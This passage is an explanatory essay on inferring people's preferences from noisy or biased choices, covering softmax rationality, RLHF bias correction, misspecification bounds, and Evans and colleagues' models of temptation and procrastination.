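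Ghosal and colleagues give a more general argument. If a person's choice is worse than the best one by d, its probability under their true reward is at most e^(−alpha × d), so the higher the assumed alpha, the more a single mistake counts against the true reward. Too low an alpha makes the robot learn slowly, but it doesn't turn good evidence into bad. They also make the stronger claim that the true reward fits a perfect chooser's behaviour best whatever alpha the robot assumes. That can't be right in general, since a reward with a bigger gap between the two options always fits a correct choice better. But a low alpha still preserves the direction of the preference, which is enough for the argument.

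The asymmetry depends on the stakes. If a wrong guess did as much harm as a right one did good, the household robot would always act on the majority and the alpha it assumed wouldn't matter. Underestimating alpha can also do harm when the robot chooses its own questions. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues gave comparisons an alpha of 10 and demonstrations an alpha of 0.1. A robot that assumed 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and using the right alphas to choose the questions made a large difference.

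More recently, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the assumed value of alpha matters. Their paper, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents a faster way to compute a posterior over rewards. Like most such methods, it needs someone to supply alpha. They picked four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in grid worlds, generated demonstrations with each, and then ran the inference on each set with all four. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Their score compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner put on the best action.

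With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower alpha than the true one. With more, the true alpha explained the data better. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that it is better overall to underestimate alpha slightly than to overestimate it. A low alpha keeps the posterior close to the prior, so the learner doesn't read too much into one or two demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret instead of this score, so the agreement between the two experiments is some evidence that the asymmetry isn't an artefact of the measure. However, both experiments used simulated softmax demonstrators on grids.

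### When the errors have a direction

Real people make systematic errors as well as random ones, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Each simulated person followed the softmax rule with an alpha of 1, but applied it to distorted values. Some were short-sighted and discounted the future too steeply. Some cared mostly about the most intense moment of a route. Others were optimists or pessimists, who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes.

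A robot that fitted alpha without modeling these biases still did better than the default with the short-sighted people and with those who focused on intense moments. This makes sense because a bias leads people to take actions that the robot's model treats as mistakes, and a lower alpha makes the robot treat every action as weaker evidence. But the fitted robot often did far worse than one that was given the exact bias.

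Fitting alpha didn't help with optimists and pessimists. The best-fitting value varied from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. When the bias was strong, no reward combined with softmax noise came close to reproducing the behaviour.

Extreme short-sightedness caused a different kind of failure. When the simulated person's discount factor was 0.1, softmax models fit the behaviour closely, but they fit it about equally well for every reward the researchers tried, so a good fit didn't show that the robot had found the right reward.

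People sometimes make errors because they overlook one aspect of the task, and a single alpha for the whole answer can't represent this. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own alpha in each question. If a person's demonstrations were careless about the distance between the coffee and a bystander, the robot tells the person it is unsure about this feature and asks them to concentrate on it. It then sets alpha to 0 for all the other features, so the answer changes only its beliefs about that distance. The robot also discards what it had inferred about the feature from the careless demonstrations. In simulation, this corrected starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the correction and the explanations each improved the robot's estimate of the reward. The simulated person attends to exactly the features the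 robot names, which real people may not do.

### Lowering alpha one comparison at a time

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. One of their examples is a famous psychology question about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second answer, which can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If enough people make this mistake while comparing a chatbot's answers, the reward model learns to reward the mistake.

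Their method gives each comparison its own alpha. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D, between 0 and 1, that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison's alpha is then

alpha = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which alpha falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a score of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.98 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.02. The judge scores the person's choice, not the question. Someone who answers the Linda question correctly keeps a high alpha, although the question is a trap.

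The main test used a published collection of about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired the correct answer with the one the bias favours, and simulated biased human feedback by marking the wrong answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to tune a small language model, Mistral-7B, and measured how often the tuned model answered new questions correctly. The untuned model did so 42.4% of the time. The table shows the results at three levels of bias in the labels.

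| Wrong labels for each correct one | Correct answers with alpha fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With alpha fixed, labels that were wrong three times out of four produced a chatbot that was wrong 98% of the time. The reward model learned that people usually prefer the biased answer, and tuning then pushed the chatbot to give the higher-scoring answer nearly every time. Fixed alphas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did just as badly, as the scale problem predicts.

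When the two answers start with equal rewards, each comparison pushes them apart with a force of half its alpha. With three wrong labels and one correct one, the correct answer therefore comes out ahead only if its label has more than three times the alpha of the wrong ones. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 easily achieve this. If the judge is less certain and gives scores of 0.4 and 0.6, the alphas are 0.73 and 0.27, a ratio of 2.7, and the wrong answer still ends up with the higher reward. With five wrong labels to one correct one, the ratio has to be more than five, so the judge's scores must be further apart.

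So the method depends on the judge. The judge picked out the more biased answer over 85% of the time for 21 of the 29 types of bias, and on each of those, adjusting alpha raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points compared with the fixed alpha. On the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by one point at most. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and found that the adjusted alphas still helped more than they hurt, though they worked this out from the alphas alone. The method also relied on some correct labels. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge tended to get things backwards, and reversed its scores if it did. They also chose k and θ to separate correct labels from biased ones.

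Lowering alpha reduces the weight of a comparison but can't reverse its direction. If every person who compared the two answers had fallen into the trap, the reward model would score the wrong answer higher at any alpha above zero and learn nothing about the question at zero. The method worked because a quarter of the labels were right and the judge could usually tell which. To correct an error that everyone makes, an observer needs a model of the bias, including its direction, and must either assume that model or learn it from the data.

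The adjusted formula also no longer describes how people choose. If the correct answer is better by 1, the alphas above give a 73% chance that a person picks it and just under a 50% chance that they pick the wrong one, which adds up to more than 100%. Because alpha depends on which answer the person picked, it now measures how far the judge agrees with them. That is fine for the Linda question, which has a logically correct answer. But if a person simply likes blunt replies and the judge mistakes this for a bias, the method will treat a real preference as noise. Horter and colleagues raise the danger of paternalism, and answer that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

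### People who are still learning

Some people choose badly because they haven't yet found out what they like. Suppose Ana moves to a new town, where she would get 1 more unit of utility from noodles than from pizza. For the first 20 weeks, she wrongly expects pizza to be better by 1. Her alpha is 1 throughout. After 40 weeks she has eaten noodles about half the time, and an observer who applies the softmax rule to the whole record concludes that she has no preference. The estimated difference rises to 0.78 after 200 weeks and 0.95 after 1,000, so the effect of her early mistakes fades slowly. Using a different alpha for the whole record wouldn't remove it.

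Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can learn from such a person. They first assume the observer knows only that the person improves, meaning that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can find the person's best option by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

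But from this assumption alone, the observer can learn at most which option is best, just as watching an error-free Ana go to the noodle bar every week doesn't show how much she likes the other restaurants.

The observer can estimate the rewards more accurately if the learner makes softmax errors around an estimate that converges on the true rewards. The observer records how often the learner picks each option, takes logarithms and divides by alpha. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of this method, made up of the observer's sampling error and the learner's remaining ignorance of the rewards. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero at about the same rate as the learner's. The limit is higher when the learner rarely picks an option, because a few more or fewer choices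 then change that option's estimated reward a lot.

### How much a wrong model matters

All of these methods assume some model of choice, and no model describes people exactly. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. The theoretical results on this question seem to contradict each other.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result of each kind. The bad news concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. For any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, and about whom the observer nonetheless makes a huge mistake. (The squared error is more than half the largest that the range of candidate rewards allows.)

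The proof uses an imaginary person whose dial settings follow the softmax rule, except that under one extreme reward the person becomes a billion times more likely to choose a setting very close to 0.4137. That range is so narrow that they would still hardly ever choose a setting in it, so the quirk barely changes their overall behaviour. But if the observer's data happen to be the setting 0.4137, a correct model of this person would lead the observer to infer the extreme reward, while the softmax rule would lead to a different one. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the actions in the data.

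Their good news is a limit on the error that rules out such people. On average over possible datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the model and the person

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the person's choices exactly and about 0.11 when someone splits their choices 73 to 27 and the model predicts an even split. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward changes steadily, the logarithm of the probability of any action must curve downwards by at least a certain amount, so that it has a single peak. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla and switches to vanilla when chocolate gets better would violate this assumption. The theorem also assumes that a single reward fits the data best.

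The guarantee is useful for fairly noisy people but too loose to be much use for very reliable ones, because it depends on c. For one softmax choice between two options, the curvature is alpha² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option, and c is the smallest value this can take. If alpha is 1 and the utility difference can be anything up to 3, 2/c is about 44. If alpha is 5, 2/c is about 260,000, because at the largest differences people almost never err, and their choices then show almost nothing about how strong the preference is.

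In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward grew slowly as the model of the human got worse. They simulated people who were short-sighted, people who overrated their control over events, and people who were still learning to play a game about landing a spacecraft. They also collected landings from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad, and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the error fell without sudden jumps. The conditions were favourable, since each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

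Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude much more pessimistically that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Their earlier paper on misspecification judged an inferred reward right or wrong by whether it gave the same best policies, or the same ranking of policies, as the true reward, so small errors counted as much as large ones. The 2024 paper instead measures how far an inferred reward is from the true one, and a model passes only if every reward that fits the observed behaviour lies within a set distance.

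The two papers disagree partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the parameters of the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this can be tiny when two rewards rank everything in opposite orders, and enormous when they differ only in scale. Suppose Ana prefers noodles over pizza by 0.004 and chooses them 50.1% of the time at an alpha of 1. If some small habit that the model leaves out lowers this to 49.9%, a softmax observer infers that she prefers pizza by 0.004. The squared error is tiny, but the ranking is backwards. This hardly matters if the observer only picks her dinner, but it could matter a great deal if a machine pursues the inferred reward in another environment where small differences grow. Hong and colleagues concede that such environments exist.

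The two results also rest on different assumptions about people and data. Skalse and Abate assume neither a unique best-fitting reward, which they say is missing in most real cases, nor strong log-concavity, which they call opaque. Hong and colleagues give examples where strong log-concavity holds and one navigation task where it fails, but no general way to tell the two apart. Their optimistic result is therefore most convincing when an observer needs to estimate only a few numbers, in a task like the one where the machine will work. Skalse and Abate's pessimistic result seems the safer guide for learning everything a person values and acting on it in new situations.

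Even where the optimistic result applies, it can guarantee almost nothing. Hong and colleagues prove that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the error, but the constant can be large. Suppose the person has four possible actions and rewards of at most 1, and is slightly more impatient than the observer assumes, with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9. The bound on the divergence is then about 7.3, more than sixty times the 0.11 for mistaking a 73–27 split for an even one. In their grid worlds, though, the divergence grew slowly with the error.

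## The walk past the donut shop: noise or temptation?

Lowering alpha makes an observer trust each choice less, but it doesn't show which way a person tends to err. Some errors go the same way every time, and an observer who treats those as noise can learn the wrong preference. Evans and colleagues instead build specific biases into the model of choice. Their main example is someone who goes out for lunch and has to pass a donut shop.

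### Errors that repeat

In *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook written with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, Evans and Stuhlmüller argue against relying on random error. Their example is Fred, who smokes every day. He has tried to quit several times and still wants to. He knows the health risks, and he knows from experience what the cravings are like.

Suppose Fred values a day without smoking more than a day with it. Given two options, a softmax chooser picks the worse one at most half the time, however low alpha is. Even at alpha = 0, the chance that Fred would smoke on 30 days in a row is about one in a billion. So an observer who allows only for softmax noise has to conclude that Fred prefers to smoke, and every cigarette strengthens that conclusion. The observer will predict Fred's behaviour very well, but, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, good predictions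 don't guarantee that the inferred preferences are right.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain why Fred keeps smoking while planning to stop. Suppose a cigarette gives him a reward of 1 when he smokes it and −1.8 a day later, with a discount rate of k = 1 per day. Today's cigarette is worth 1 − 1.8/2 = 0.1, so he smokes it. Tomorrow's cigarette, seen from today, is worth 1/2 − 1.8/3 = −0.1, so he plans to stop tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, and he smokes again.

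The textbook argues that Fred's smoking isn't explained by a false belief, such as believing for a few minutes a day that smoking is good for him. Beliefs change in response to evidence, and a craving changes what Fred wants without giving him evidence about the world. This overlooks that a craving might be evidence of how much he would enjoy the next cigarette, but after years of smoking he already knows that.

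Random error is still a reasonable model for some tasks, such as throwing a ball or judging where a distant sound came from. It is a poor model of predictable mistakes. If one alpha applied to all of Fred's decisions, a value low enough to account for his smoking would also make him erratic at everything else.

Modeling mistakes as random noise also doesn't show which way a person erred. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, imagine a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. An observer who knows that people usually underestimate such work can favor the first explanation, but knowing only that people are noisy gives no reason to prefer either.

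### Two walks to lunch

The lunch example takes place on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. In the textbook's layout, the walker starts on a street that runs north. D1 is four steps away, to the west. The cafe is seven steps away by the shortest route, which goes up the street and right past the door of D2. Two steps up the street, a detour leaves to the east, passes the Noodle Shop and comes out near the cafe. This route takes nine steps in all. Walkers can't turn back.

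Alice walks up the street towards the cafe, then turns off and eats at D2. Beth, whose preferences are similar, takes the detour and eats at the cafe. Neither walk is efficient. If Alice wants donuts, D1 is closer and sells the same ones, and if she wants the cafe, she should keep going. Beth takes two more steps than she needs to.

The walker gets an immediate utility on arriving at a restaurant and a delayed utility one step later. In the textbook these stand for how good the food tastes and how good the person feels afterwards. This split lets the model represent a temptation. Evans and colleagues don't tie the story to particular numbers, but the following values reproduce both walks. A donut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, for a total of 0. The cafe is worth 0 on arrival and 6 a step later. With k set to 1 per step and no noise, D2 is worth 10/6 − 10/7 = 0.24 from the start,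 which is five steps away. The table gives the other values, calculated the same way.

| Where the walker is | D1 | D2 | Cafe, short way | Cafe, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Junction | – | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Beside D2 | – | 1.67 | 1.20 | – |

Both at the start and at the junction, Alice thinks the cafe by the short way is best. When she is beside D2, the donut's pleasure is one step away and counts as 5, while its downside is two steps away and counts as only 3.33. The donut is then worth 1.67 to her, compared with 1.20 for the cafe. Beth values the options the same way, but she knows she would choose the donut once she was beside D2. From the junction, she therefore compares a donut worth 0.50 by the short way with a cafe lunch worth 0.67 by the detour.

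### One line of difference

The model produces both walkers from the same two formulas. The first is the softmax rule for taking action a on a square s, and the second gives the expected utility that goes into it:

P(a) ∝ e^(alpha × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k × d) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U(s, a) is the utility the walker gets at that step, and d is how many steps into the future the walker is imagining. The second term covers the rest of the walk, where s′ is the next square and a′ is the action the walker expects to take there. When the walker actually takes a step, d is 0.

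The two types differ only in how they predict a′. A naive walker sets the delay there to d + 1, so at the start a naive Alice compares the two lunches as they look from a distance and expects to walk past D2. A sophisticated walker sets it to 0. The two predictions agree for an agent who doesn't discount (k = 0). Noise affects the predictions as well as the steps, so a walker with a low alpha expects to make mistakes later.

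A walker may also not know which restaurants are open. The model then gives her a probability for each possibility. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she walks and sees more, and averages expected utility over them.

### Five unknowns at once

The observer sees only the route and has to infer the walker's utilities, beliefs, discount constant k, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated) and alpha. The probability of a route is the product of the softmax probabilities of its steps. Evans and colleagues give every unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divide each range into a grid of values, and use a program to compute the posterior for every combination, as in the calculation for Ben's ten dinners.

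If Alice knows where everything is and which places are open, the program infers from her route that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than donuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted D2. With the numbers above, the cafe's delayed utility must be between 3 and 8.3. Below 3 she would have gone to D1, and above 8.3 she would have walked past D2 to the cafe.

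An observer can't tell noise from naivety by the route alone, so the conclusion depends heavily on how likely they thought high noise was beforehand. In a simplified version with only two hypotheses, Alice either walks completely at random or is naive and chooses without noise. In the second case, her cafe utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. A random walker has three ways to leave the start, two at the junction and two beside D2, so she has a 1 in 12 chance (8%) of taking Alice's route. A naive walker takes it if her cafe utility is between 3 and 8.3, which has a 27% chance.

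| Prior probability that Alice is random | Probability that she is naive, after one walk | After two identical walks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 76% | 97% |
| 90% | 26% | 81% |

After one walk, either noise or temptation can look more likely, depending on the prior. A second identical walk is much stronger evidence for temptation than the first, because a naive walker with the right utilities is certain to repeat herself, whereas a random walker again has only a 1 in 12 chance of doing so. It takes repeated walks to tell a systematic error from a random one.

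The choice of explanation also affects what an observer can infer about Alice's preferences. If she is naive, she certainly prefers the cafe, but if she walks at random, the observer learns nothing from her route about what she likes.

### Beth and the closed noodle shop

Beth's detour also takes her past the Noodle Shop. She may have been avoiding donuts or walking at random, but if the shop was closed and she didn't know it, she may instead have set out for noodles, found the door locked and gone on to the cafe.

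The program considers all of these, and its posterior links the unknowns. If Beth was confident that the shop was open, her route is most plausible when she likes noodles a lot, because only then would she have gone there. If she thought it was closed, how much she likes noodles wouldn't affect her route, so the observer learns nothing about her taste for them. To infer whether Beth likes noodles, an observer therefore has to know or guess whether she thought the shop was open.

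Her discount constant k and her liking for the cafe are also linked. If she cares little about the cafe, no value of k explains the detour, since she would have gone straight to D1. If she cares about it a great deal and k is small, she could have trusted herself to walk past D2. With k = 1 and the numbers above, the cafe's delayed utility must be between 4.5 and 8.3. A higher k would raise that range.

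### Donuts twice, salad once

The most striking result concerns one person's choices on three occasions. On the first, a road is closed and the person eats donuts. On the second, the person takes Beth's detour and eats at the cafe. On the third, the donut chain has an extra branch, and the person eats donuts again.

An observer who only counted lunches would favour donuts. The method from the first section, with a utility difference of 1 either way and alpha at 1, gives a 73% chance that the person prefers donuts after two donut lunches and one salad. The program of Evans and colleagues instead gives a 59% chance, give or take 5 points, that the person prefers the cafe. It does so because it allows for sophistication, meaning that people can foresee giving in to temptation. A sophisticated person who can't reach the cafe without passing a donut shop may as well go straight to the nearest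 donuts. The two donut lunches are then what someone who prefers the cafe but is tempted by donuts would do on those streets, while the long detour is hard to explain if the person prefers donuts.

When the researchers removed time inconsistency from the model, the inferred preference switched to donuts, and the model had to treat the detour on the second occasion as noise. A person noisy enough to take the detour by accident could do almost anything next, so the model's predictions of future lunches were spread over many possibilities. In Fred's case the softmax model predicted well but misread the preference, whereas here it does worse at both.

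A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1. The authors report that it rises as they lower the prior probability of high noise, so an observer who initially thought people were very erratic would end up closer to even odds.

### The person who never tries the new place

Time inconsistency is one of several biases the model can include. The textbook applies the same method to people who don't look far ahead. Suppose someone knows one restaurant, where a meal is worth c, and has noticed a new one. They think the new one has a 30% chance of being worth 20 on every visit and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. They go to the familiar restaurant.

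When a perfect planner chooses the familiar restaurant first, the minimum value of c this implies depends on how many meals they have left. Trying the new place risks one bad meal, but a good discovery can be enjoyed on every later visit. With two meals left, c must be at least 9.2, and with ten left, at least 16.2. A person who thinks only about the next meal compares c with 0.3 × 20 = 6, however many meals remain.

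So an observer who assumes perfect planning will conclude that the person likes the familiar restaurant very much, and the longer the horizon, the stronger the liking they will infer. An observer who allows for short-sightedness can explain the same choice with a much lower c. In the textbook's simulation, with prizes of chocolate and champagne, the gap between the two estimates grew with the horizon.

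Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, extend the idea to limits on thinking. They model a person as running a planning procedure that improves its answer step by step, whereas the usual approach adds the same amount of noise to every optimal decision. The observer infers how many steps the person can take, along with the person's goals. People who can take only a few steps make mistakes because they stop early, and they tend to make them on hard problems.

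### Three experiments with human judges

To check whether the program's inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen the same person go to the cafe twice, and they knew that the person was well informed. They scored the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The other explanations included wanting variety, liking long walks and simply preferring donuts.

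This result favours the model, but the set-up helped it. Two earlier lunches at the cafe show that the walker likes it, which rules out most competing explanations. People also couldn't choose "made a random mistake", because it wasn't on the list. The researchers took that list from a pilot study in which people wrote their own explanations, though, so random mistakes can't have been among the most common ideas.

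The second experiment removed the information about the walker's earlier lunches and about what the walker knew. Its participants, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, wrote explanations in their own words, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. False beliefs and plain preferences now rated above temptation. For Alice's walk, one person suggested that the walker "did not know there was a closer location", and others thought the second donut branch might be better. For Beth's walk, people proposed that the walker had been on the way to the Noodle Shop.

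The program also ranked temptation below the other explanations. A naive walker takes Alice's route only if the cafe's value falls in a narrow range, whereas someone who doesn't know about D1 will take it almost regardless of how much they like donuts. Bayes' rule favours the explanation that fits a wider range of preferences. This counts in the method's favour, because a program built to detect temptation didn't find it everywhere. It also means that one odd walk by a stranger is weak evidence of temptation, whether a person or a program is judging it.

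Evans and colleagues also report that the program and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations for each walk. With only four categories, this shows little more than that "other" came last. The small size of "other" is more interesting, because a softmax model can explain an inefficient route only as the walker's mistake, and hardly anyone gave that explanation.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged whether the walker preferred the cafe or the donuts, and 54% chose the cafe. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, compare it with the program's 59%, and give a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points. With 50 people, though, 7 points is one standard error, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 40% to 68%. If all 50 had answered by tossing a coin, the cafe would have received at least 54% about one time in three.

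So the experiment doesn't show that people lean towards the cafe. But it is evidence against the idea that people simply count lunches, because then almost everyone would have said donuts. Even at the bottom of the wider interval, two in five people preferred an explanation that goes against most of the choices they had seen.

The match between 54% and 59% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 54% is a share of people and the 59% is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59% sure that the walker preferred the cafe and had given their best guess, all 50 would have said "cafe". The two figures should agree only if someone who is 59% sure says "cafe" 59% of the time. Asking each participant how sure they were would have given a fairer comparison.

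### Judging without the right answer

Alice and Beth are invented, so inferences about what they like can't be checked against the truth. Evans and colleagues used human judges because people have plenty of practice at working out what others want in familiar situations. That is reasonable for choices about lunch, but it means the experiments measure whether the program reasons as people do, not whether its conclusions are correct. *Learning Structured Preferences* draws the same distinction for simpler models of this kind, which assume that people act rationally. Those models don't require people to be rational, only to assume that others are when interpreting them. If the human judges attribute too much to temptation, a program that agrees with them will make the same mistake.

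The Future of Life Institute, which funded the research project, describes a better test than human guesses in its profile *AI Researcher Owain Evans*. The team planned to run its algorithms on real-world data and compare the results with people's own judgments of their preferences, so Fred himself could say whether he wants to quit. The 2016 paper doesn't make this comparison, but it lists finding an alternative to human guesses as a priority for further work. Fred's answer still wouldn't settle whether what he wants from a distance, with the discounting taken out, is what he really prefers. The case of the unused gym membership addresses that question.

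The priors would matter even with a perfect measure. Even a uniform prior over a limited range depends on where someone sets the limits. In the two-hypothesis version of Alice's walk, raising the upper limit on the cafe's utility from 20 to 40 halves the chance that a naive walker would take her route. With even prior odds, the probability that she is naive falls from 76% to 62%, although she took the same route.

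The hyperbolic curve is also an assumption. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) found nearly the same curve when people valued payoffs in similarly complicated problems that involved no delay. Some of what an observer reads as a high k may therefore come from difficulty with the arithmetic, which is a different kind of error.

Observing Alice's lunch choices under more varied conditions would do more to reveal her preferences than choosing better priors. Suppose D2 closes for a week, and Alice knows it. If she is naive and prefers the cafe, she walks up the street as before and this time gets there. If she wants donuts, she goes to D1. If she walks at random, she ends up in different places. By Friday the observer should have a fair idea which of these explanations is right.

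## The student who finishes on the last day: delay read as indifference, then as noise

An observer who watches someone with a deadline can see the same person face the same choice day after day, which one walk to lunch does not show. Steinhardt and Evans devised a case in which such a record is still misleading, and the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* works through it with code.

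A student has a tedious paper to write, and each day she either works or waits. Working takes one day and some effort, and it earns her a reward, R, the day after. The reward shrinks a little for each day she waits, because it is better to hand a paper in early, and she can't earn it after the deadline. The observer sees what she does each day and wants to infer R, which stands for how much she cares about finishing.

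In the example below, the student has ten days, doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and each day of waiting takes 0.01 off the reward. Fixing that loss at 1 sets the scale of her utilities, so the observer can estimate alpha and R separately rather than only their product.

### Day one or never

Suppose the student never errs and doesn't discount the future. Finishing on day 1 is worth R − 1 to her, finishing on day 2 is worth R − 1.01, and so on down to R − 1.09 on day 10. She finishes on day 1 if R is more than 1 and never does the work if R is less than 1.

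Discounting by a fixed percentage per day doesn't change this, because a day's delay shrinks the cost and the reward in the same proportion.

An observer who assumes the student always chooses optimally therefore concludes from the first day of waiting that R is at most 1. If the student then works on day 10, as many do, R must be at least 1.09. No reward satisfies both conditions, so the observer's inference fails, as it did after a single slip in the earlier example.

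### Why tomorrow always looks better

Now suppose the student is a naive hyperbolic discounter with R = 4 and k = 2 per day. On day 1, she feels the full cost of working today, while the reward is a day away and counts as a third of its value, so working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33. If she puts the work off until tomorrow, the cost is a day away and the reward two days away, so the plan is worth −1/3 + 3.99/5 = 0.46.

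Postponing the paper saves her 0.67 in effort, as she feels it today, and loses her 0.54 in reward. So she waits, intending to work tomorrow. The next day the sums are almost the same and she waits again. On day 10 she can't postpone it any more. Working is worth 0.30 and not working is worth nothing, so she writes the paper.

Ignoring the small cost of waiting, a naive student leaves the work until the last day if R is between 1 + k and 1 + 2k. With k = 2, that means between 3 and 5. Below 3, the work isn't worth doing even at the deadline, and above 5, she does it on the first day. So when an observer sees last-minute work, the higher they think k is, the higher they must think R is.

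A sophisticated student with the same R and k, and no noise, would finish on day 1. She knows that she would work on day 10 if she hadn't finished by then, and on days 8 and 9 she would choose to wait until day 10. But on day 7, finishing at once is worth 0.31 to her and finishing on day 10 is worth only 0.29, so she would work on day 7. By the same reasoning, she would wait on days 5 and 6 but work on day 4, and wait on days 2 and 3 but work on day 1. To an observer, she looks just like someone with no self-control problem. With an eleven-day deadline, she would finish on day 2.

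### Three explanations of one record

Real students also choose noisily, so let alpha be 20 and suppose the observer sees nine days of waiting followed by a day of work. The observer considers three hypotheses about the student: she is time-consistent and cares about the paper (R = 4), she is time-consistent and hardly cares (R = 0.8, less than the cost of the work), or she is naive and cares (R = 4, k = 2). The table gives the probability of the ten-day record under each hypothesis, applying the softmax rule to every day and allowing for the student's expectation that she may slip later.

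| Hypothesis | Nine days of waiting | Work on day 10 | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, cares | 0.0004 | almost 1 | 0.0004 |
| Consistent, hardly cares | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Naive, cares | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

A consistent student who cares loses very little by waiting one more day, so at this alpha she waits about 42% of the time and is very unlikely to wait nine times in a row. A consistent student who hardly cares waits easily, but by day 10 working would leave her 0.29 worse off, and she works by mistake only about one time in 330. The naive student, whose expected slips slightly lower the value of waiting to 0.45, waits with a probability of 92% to 94% each day and then almost certainly works. The record is about 180 times as probable if the student is naive as it is if she is indifferent, and about 1,200 times as probable as it is if she is consistent and cares.

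The order of the evidence matters too. Suppose two observers each start with a 50% probability that the student cares. One considers only consistent students. The other splits that 50% equally between a consistent student who cares and a naive one who cares. The table shows how each observer's probability that she cares changes.

| What the observer has seen | Consistent students only | Naive students allowed |
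|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 3 days of waiting | 7% | 31% |
| 6 days of waiting | 0.6% | 25% |
| 9 days of waiting | 0.05% | 22% |
| 9 days of waiting, then work | 13% | 99% |

The observer who allows only consistent students treats each day of waiting as strong evidence of indifference, since a student who cared should have started by now. The observer who also allows naive students learns much less from the waiting, because a naive student who cares and a consistent student who doesn't would both wait. After nine days this observer still thinks there is about a one in five chance that she cares, and her work on day 10 then shows that she does.

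### The estimate that jumps back

The published version leaves alpha, which sets the softmax noise, unknown. For a student who has nine days and works on the last, Steinhardt and Evans plotted the average estimate of R after each day under two models. In the first, the student is optimal apart from softmax noise. In the second, she may instead be a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown k.

After the student had waited six days, the first model gave a probability near 1 that she valued the paper less than the effort it required. When she did the work on the last possible day, the model's estimate of R rose back to roughly where it had started. The model that allowed for discounting never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

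The textbook's code shows why. It uses eight candidate rewards (0.5 and the whole numbers from 2 to 8), and only the lowest is too small to outweigh the effort of the work. The penalty for waiting is also larger than in the example above, at 0.1 a day. Alpha can be 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and in the second model k can take five values from 0 to 4.

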